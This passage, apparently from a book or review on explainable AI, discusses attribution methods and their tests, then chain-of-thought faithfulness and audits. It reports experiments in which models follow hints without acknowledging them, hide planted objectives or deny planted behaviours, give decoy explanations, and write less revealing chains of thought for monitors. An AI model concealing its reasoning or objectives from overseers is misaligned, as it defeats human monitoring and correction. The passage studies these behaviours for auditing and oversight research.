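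They therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99 per cent accurate, so each must have relied on its own object. In another, they placed two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation had failed in 2018, but here both it and plain gradients highlighted the relevant object and produced maps that differed clearly from those of an untrained network.

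This only partly vindicates guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared just two methods and relied on looking at example maps, which the 2018 experiments had shown can be misleading. If a map of an ordinary photograph would look the same for an untrained network, a user still can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything, even if it highlights the right object. But their experiments show that failure on one set of pictures is not enough to reject a method for every task.

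They also concluded that the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both of theirs passed. Passing had meanwhile become a selling point, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows. Whether a method passes also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and found that one of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, gives high-quality explanations that pass.

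### Deleting features

If an explanation identifies the features that matter, removing them should change the output. The earlier credit applicant, whose high income and low debt earn her a score of 80, shows how much depends on what the tester removes. Suppose a user reads each attribution as a forecast of how far the score would fall, and adds the two together when both features change:

| Change | Actual fall | Forecast from Shapley values | Forecast from gradients |
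|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| High debt | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 110 |

A researcher who changes one feature at a time would call the gradient the more faithful explanation, and one who changes both would choose Shapley values. (The gradient does this well on single changes only because the formula is a straight line in each feature separately.)

Madsen and colleagues build this choice into their definition. For them, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated family of changes, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is agreement. If $\Delta$ is the actual change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the attribution implies, then

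$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. With a tolerance of 10 points, Shapley values fail on both single changes in the table. The other condition is validity, which requires that the model's training covered changes of the kind in question. A network that never saw pictures with grey patches may respond strangely to one, and a fall in its output may then have little to do with what the patch covers.

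Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain as a remedy in 2019. The tester deletes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new model has been trained on data with gaps, but it is not the model being explained. Suppose that everyone with high income also has low debt, and that the bank's model uses only income. A correct explanation ranks income first. When the tester deletes income, the new model uses debt instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation does badly on the test. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people who need post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model, and so cannot retrain it.

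Surrogates run into the same conflict. The income-only tree from the previous section differs from the bank's model only on applicants who do not exist, so an auditor has to invent one to expose the tree's error. The training data included no such applicant, so this test lacks validity, and the bank could reply that its model's output for that applicant is meaningless.

Researchers have also run sanity checks on the scores they compute from such deletions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* reports that earlier work concluded these scores are unreliable. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that randomising, deleting and retraining test different properties, so a method can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

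### Methods that disagree

Researchers can compare explanations without knowing which one is right. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another treated it as a reason to approve.

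The interviewees did not mind that the methods gave different numbers, because the scales differ. They wanted the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these wishes into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. Two further measures compare the order of a chosen set of features.

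One study applied six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, which means that on average about one or fewer of the top 11 words held the same position in both lists. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of pixels (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

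Some of the measures overstate how much the methods agree. The defendants' records have only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 even if the explanations were random. The low figures for text and pixels are harder to dismiss, and disagreement generally grew with the number of features.

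In a second study, about two dozen researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations of the same prediction and said which they would rely on. They judged that 68 per cent of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. In 86 per cent of responses, they either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

Shapley values for the same applicant can differ with the baseline and still be correct, so disagreement between explanations does not prove that one is false. Agreement does not prove that they are true either, because methods can share a flaw. Integrated gradients and a simpler method, the gradient multiplied by the input, agreed strongly throughout the tests on defendants and loans. They were also the two methods whose maps kept the outline of the bird in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, because both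 multiply by the input.

For that reason, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses only part of the difficulty. It proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree about it, and letting the user set how much disagreement to allow. It leaves open whether the explanations are true. The training could still help indirectly if it makes the model closer to linear, since most methods give correct answers for linear models.

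Retraining produces another kind of disagreement. Suppose again that high income and low debt always go together. Two training runs could give equally accurate models, one that reads only income and one that reads only debt. A faithful ranking would put income on top for the first model and debt on top for the second. A ranking that stays the same across runs must therefore be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this for strongly correlated features in a four-line, computer-checked argument. An auditor who wants stable explanations from a bank that retrains its model every month would have to treat such features as a group.

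### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

The theorem of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, applies to a single fixed model. It concerns questions about how the output responds when one feature changes near the case at hand, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if she earned a little more. It covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

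$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or the training data does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and follow a few straight segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

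A score that depends only on income is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let income run from 0 to 1, let the applicant be at 0.8, and let the baseline be an income of 0. The three models below follow straight lines between the points:

| Model | Income 0 | Income 0.7 | Income 0.8 (applicant) | Income 0.9 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
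| C | 70 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0, so models A and B receive the same attribution, although a pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts her under B. Models A and C receive different attributions, although they behave identically near the applicant. The attribution measures the total rise in score from the baseline, and the model can produce or reverse that rise at incomes irrelevant to the applicant's question. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the same construction can be applied to one feature while the others contribute nothing.

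Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 60 declares that the score is rising with probability $p$. She gives the same answer for A and B, so she is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$. The two always add up to 1, as they would if she had ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a matching pair of models exists for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, and hence that

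$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are her worst-case chances of being right about each kind of model. A linear model escapes because its slope near the applicant is the same as its slope everywhere else.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is common. They prove that for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ chosen at random and a baseline within a certain range, the attribution and the slope differ in sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers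 by running the network on 20 altered copies of each case.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but this result is less relevant to practice because the questions concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about.

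Researchers do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a *Nature* study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival. As Model C shows, a feature can have a real effect even when its attribution is zero.

Their alternative is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a given case, the user tries $n$ random values of it and checks whether any of them moves the output by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the values lie within a distance $\delta$, this procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

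$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L$ at 1, $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $\delta$ at 0.05, five runs of the model detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten pixels that could form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect the effect more than 90 per cent of the time. The user also has to know $L$, which is rarely available for a large network.

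### Narrower questions

SHAP's output is still correct as accounting. Sixty points is the difference between model A's score for the applicant and its score for somebody with no income, but it is a mistake to read that number as advice about a pay rise. Gradients, by contrast, are reliable for sufficiently small changes, where Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can always tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature. A user who states the question first can often find a method that is valid for it, though the answer may be too narrow to be of much use.

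The same reasoning weakens the common complaint that post-hoc explanations are unstable, meaning that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations. Leonelli attributes this instability to approximating a complex model by a simpler one, but sometimes the model itself causes it. In the earlier example of the capped credit score, the gradient for income is about 60 for an applicant just below the cap and zero for one just above it. Both gradients are correct, and a method that gave the two applicants the same gradient would be wrong about at least one. Instability counts against an explanation only if the model's behaviour does not also change between the inputs.

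Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and argue that faithfulness may be unnecessary for some purposes, such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. They would judge an explanation by how well it helps people perform a stated task. Researchers would first run experiments with people to establish that an automatic score predicts this performance. The score could then replace some of the experiments, which are slow and expensive.

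### What researchers and practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that the field has developed methods before deciding what they are for. The group includes Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who worked with Krishna on the disagreement study. Of the 617 conference papers they classified with a language model, 77 per cent offered a new method, while 11 per cent contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Fifty-six per cent included a claimed test of faithfulness, and 11 per cent reported a study with users. The language model recorded only claims, so the share with a sound test of faithfulness could be much smaller. Half of the papers were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations.

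Their survey had 43 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models in the project they described. The other 34 had used post-hoc methods, and gave these answers when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct (they could choose more than one):

| Check | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
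| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Made no check | 8 |

The most common check measures plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with expert knowledge. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark, a faithful explanation will contradict the radiologist and score poorly on this check. Five of the eight people who made no check assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen of the 34 said they had not known how to check quality.

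Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately. All nine users of interpretable models said the same, and seven of them chose "significantly". The groups are too small and too different to compare, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood.

They also consider the objection that theory usually follows practice in machine learning, where engineers built working neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. They answer that those engineers could see progress in falling error rates on shared benchmarks. Research on explanation has no comparable measure, so many new methods may not advance it. They ask future authors to define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, name a real application,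 and evaluate the method there with the people who would use it.

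## What a model says about itself, and models trained to conceal

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications can ask the model why it refused one, without needing a second network, a baseline or access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) attributes the appeal of such self-explanations to the fact that they are easy to get and often seem convincing. Convincing explanations are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not necessarily faithful.

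Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers of reasoning models encourage long chains through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the model for good results. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and some developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

### How the text relates to the computation

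A language model chooses each fragment of text by running everything written so far through all its layers. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer that follows it, but an explanation requested after the answer cannot have affected that answer. In both cases, the text shows only the output of the calculations inside the layers, not the calculations themselves.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A researcher can change 340 to 350 in the text and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 418, the model was using the written step. If it stays at 408, the layers found the answer some other way, and the written steps are only a plausible explanation. Even when the model uses a written step, the text explains only part of the computation, because it doesn't show how the layers worked out that 17 × 4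 is 68.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found the text's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined single steps in 16 models, and calls a step necessary if the answer depends on it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions.

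A step can be unnecessary without being false. If the text gives 340 twice, deleting just one mention leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may be using both. Some tasks in that comparison, such as deciding whether a review is positive, may not need written steps at all.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the explanation for refusing an applicant is her debts, an observer can guess whether the bank's model would accept her with smaller debts. The test compares the guesses of observers who have seen the explanation with those of observers who have not.

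This is a good test of whether the explanation contains information about the model. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, for the same reason that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without working as the model does.

### Anthropic's hint experiments

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a chain of thought mentions something known to have influenced the answer. Young describes the design, which runs as follows:

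1. Give the model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Chen's team used six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25 per cent of the cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of cases.

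Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers publish the weights, with 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. A language model acting as judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the least forthcoming model to 89.9 per cent for the most, and varied with the type of hint:

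| What the hint tells the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

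(The sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list. It caused too few switches to be useful.)

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may all have raised the score. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one experiment than for measuring how faithful each one is.

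Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. If rewording a question changed a model's answer 9 per cent of the time, a third of those changes would land on the hinted answer by chance, producing about 180 switches for each type of hint. That is more than a quarter of the 650 in the table's first row. In such cases, omitting the hint from the chain of thought is correct.

The final answers that users see are even less informative. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may just leave it out, as they do most of their reasoning when they write a short answer.

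### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat an omission as a falsehood. A network's computation is spread across many units, so any short text about it has to leave things out. They ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed. They then ran two other tests on the failures. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. For one of the three models, training it to forget a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. Much of the text that failed the hint test was therefore connected to the answer.

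They also had each model answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that reach the hinted answer mention it, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this came close to 90 per cent for Google's Gemma at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in data tags or in marks beside the answer. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

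The measure is generous, however. If 10 chains in 100 mention the hint, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of 16 drawn from those 100 does. Someone who reads a single chain has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

Their most informative finding is that a hint can affect a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint towards answer B may lead the model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to choose B. The arguments help cause the answer and are not made up afterwards to justify it, but a reader will still think that the model chose B on the merits. Lipton's admissions officer, who sincerely cites "leadership", is in much the same position.

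Whether such an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student checking the steps of a proof can use a chain of thought that omits the professor's opinion. The same chain of thought would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether that opinion changes the model's answers. The auditor would do better to remove the opinion and run the model again.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

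Developers who monitor chains of thought need them to contain evidence of what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the company's most capable model, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, which resembled the hint experiments, the question was whether a change to the input had affected Astra's answer. In others, it was which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72,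 and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains were shorter, were more often empty or nearly so, and often left out the evidence. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, but it remained in a test involving patients' opinions on health questions. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

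In the same test, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This reverses the pattern in Young's experiment, where the chains of thought revealed more than the answers, so neither kind of text is reliably more revealing than the other.

Astra also needs written reasoning less often. When OpenAI prevented it from writing any, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it, so a more capable model can write a less informative chain even if nobody has trained it to hide anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training did not directly grade the chains, and it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. If the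 trend continues, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that it can detect misbehaviour.

Changes in model design could take this further. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Their concern was not necessarily that Astra itself was harder to monitor.

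### Pando: models trained to explain themselves badly

If a model's own account is unreliable, an auditor might learn more by examining its internals. This is difficult to test, because a tool may seem to work when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built models for which they controlled what an auditor could learn by asking.

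They started with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained copies of it to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or flagging a breach of policy. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used between one and four of the fields, and the researchers kept only copies that applied their tree correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. They trained 720 copies, divided equally between three kinds of training:

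- **Faithful explanation:** the copy learned to add a short reason that named the fields in its real rule.
- **Unfaithful explanation:** it learned to give reasons from a decoy rule that used none of the same fields.
- **No explanation:** it learned only the decisions.

The language model GPT-5.1, acting as evaluator, then received ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in some conditions, the output of one tool. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second model applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The score was the share of the planted model's decisions that the second model predicted correctly.

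Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Call the best accuracy that any evaluator could reach without the tool $A_0$, and the best she could reach with it $A_1$. Then

$$A_0 \;\le\; A_1 \;\le\; A_0 + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

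The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output gives the evaluator about the decision beyond what she already has. The first inequality holds because she can always ignore the tool. For the second, if she thinks the model's decision will be yes with probability $p$, her best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$. The tool's output changes $p$, and her accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, this average is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$.

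If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.02, a tool can add at most ten percentage points. The limit is loose when $I$ is large. A tool that settles a question with two equally likely answers supplies 0.69 units, for which the formula gives a limit of 59 points, but the actual gain can't exceed 50 because the evaluator could already score 50% by guessing.

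The formula also treats a false explanation as evidence. An evaluator who knew that the unfaithful copies never name a field from their real rule could cross off every field they named. The evaluators in the experiment did not know this. Their scores, as percentages, were:

| What the evaluator saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
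| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a modified gradient) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens (the words each layer is closest to producing) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it had learned to do so faithfully, and was slightly worse than using no method when it had learned to mislead. Only the two gradient methods helped in all three conditions, by about three to six points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing took far more effort to develop but made no reliable difference.

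The gradients were better at finding which fields mattered than at recovering the rule. For models that gave no explanation, the evaluator scored 78 per cent on naming the right fields with relevance patching, against 62 per cent without any tool. To recover the rule, the evaluator also needed the cut-off values, such as the price above which the model's answer is no. For rules with four fields, every tool's score fell to between 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing.

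Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended mainly on whether a field was in the rule, while logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was. With the logit lens, "price" might score highly in every model, even those that ignored price.

A simple program that used the fact that the rule was a decision tree, but had no access to the internals, did nearly as well as the best tool. It generated many trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined them by vote. It scored 78.5 per cent on the unfaithful models, against 78.7 for relevance patching.

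The poor result for sparse autoencoders deserves some caution. Zhong and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained before anyone planted these rules, so the autoencoders may have had no features for the rules. The models were also small, and the evaluators could not choose their own test inputs as a real auditor would.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automatic scorer used in its training would rate highly. Four teams of people who did not know about this training searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

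The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to bring out the behaviour. There were only four teams, and the same three had both the weights and the data, so nobody can tell which kind of access made the difference. A team that can search the training data may find the objective there without examining the network. The result is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability methods in particular do.

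In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such audits on a larger scale, building 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and do not admit to it when asked. A language model investigated them using various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Models that had learned the behaviour from written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and further training against confession made audits harder. Zhong and colleagues object that this design does not limit how many questions the investigator asks, so it cannot show how much a tool adds beyond persistent questioning.

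Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately train a model so that standard explanation methods give a misleading picture of it.

### From planted concealment to ordinary models

These audits cannot show how often ordinary models conceal anything, because the experimenters planted the concealment. Finding a planted objective also does not mean that the same team would find one that arose by accident. The teams in Anthropic's exercise knew they were looking for something, and the objective had a single cause that somebody could confirm afterwards. The differences between the models in *AuditBench* suggest that results depend heavily on how a model acquired a behaviour, and nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour an accidental one would resemble.

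Failures are more informative than successes. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that cannot recover a rule with a few named fields is unlikely to manage a harder audit. That seems right for gradients, whose scores dropped when the rule had only four fields. It is less certain for sparse autoencoders, which might do better if researchers trained them on the model under investigation.

The hint experiments found that ordinary models give unfaithful accounts of themselves without being trained to conceal anything. Those experiments added hints to the prompt but did not change the model. Young also cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that chains of thought are often unfaithful even when nobody has inserted a hint. An auditor therefore has reason to distrust a model's account of itself without assuming that the model is hiding anything.

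She can use one part of the Pando study's method on a model whose rule nobody knows. She can write down the rule she infers from a lender's model and count how often it correctly predicts the model's next 90 decisions, which gives her the same kind of score the evaluators got. She can't tell from that score whether her rule uses the same fields as the model.

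## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An auditor can test her understanding of a lender's model by writing down the rule she thinks it follows and checking that rule against the model's next 90 decisions. A loan officer who works with the model every day needs to know when to overrule it, and a faithful explanation may not help her do that. For example, she could not use a full trace of a neural network's arithmetic to spot a mistake. A language model's written argument might help her even if it is unfaithful, because it can remind her of a fact she had overlooked, including one that played no part in the model's decision. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people to find out whether they are useful.

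### Prediction, reliance, decisions and trust

In some experiments, participants guess what the model will output, which tests whether they understand it. Others measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers may also compare participants' final decisions with the correct answers, or ask participants how much they trust the model.

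Reliance and decision quality are linked. Suppose the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, people accept a share $a$ of its right answers, and they reach the right answer in a share $r$ of the cases it gets wrong. Their accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

A persuasive explanation can make people more likely to follow correct advice, which raises $a$, and less likely to reject wrong advice, which lowers $r$. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, $a$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, accuracy goes up from 77 to 84 per cent. People make better decisions on average but catch fewer of the model's mistakes. A trial that reports only accuracy would not show this loss, and a trial in which the model is always right cannot measure $r$. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the second limitation,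 which its authors acknowledge. Participants saw only correct advice, so the explanations may have improved accuracy by making them more willing to agree with any advice.

### Saliency maps, reward bars and after-action review

The Oregon State team in DARPA's programme tested which kind of explanation works best. It trained an agent to play a simple game in which a tank chooses which of four quadrants to attack. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, saw one of four versions: no explanation, saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, bar charts that split its predicted score by type of reward, or both. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their version included. At the end they described in writing how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

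*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports that people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The reward bars had a significant effect, while the saliency maps had a weaker one that could have been chance (p = 0.086). In every group, people's success at predicting the agent's decisions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues concluded in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no single version of the explanations was best.

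The team then built an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible moves. The full tree is a complete and accurate account of each decision, but it is far too large to read, so the interface showed only five of the 20 moves at the top. While watching people use it, the researchers noticed that participants had to work out how to study the explanations as well as understand the agent. So they borrowed a method from the US Army, which has used after-action reviews since the 1970s. Before each decision, reviewers say what they expect to happen. Afterwards they say what happened, why, and what they would change.

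Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether a review procedure helps people find errors in an AI agent's reasoning. They randomly assigned 65 people who knew strategy games but not AI to work with or without the procedure. Both groups saw the same explanations and looked for the same ten errors, such as a forecast of two soldiers from a building that can produce only one. The review group found 23 per cent of the errors, and the other group found 8 per cent. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of errors the review group found was about three times as large.

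Since the explanations were identical, the improvement came from what people did with them. The review group still missed more than three quarters of the ten errors, and on average more than four fifths of the problems they reported did not match any of them.

### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Its rounded predictions for the test apartments were nearly always the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

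In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they did not follow its predictions more closely.

More surprisingly, people who could see the model's formula corrected one of its errors less than people who could not. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. Seeing the formula made people worse at catching this mistake even though the formula was the model itself, and therefore a perfectly faithful explanation.

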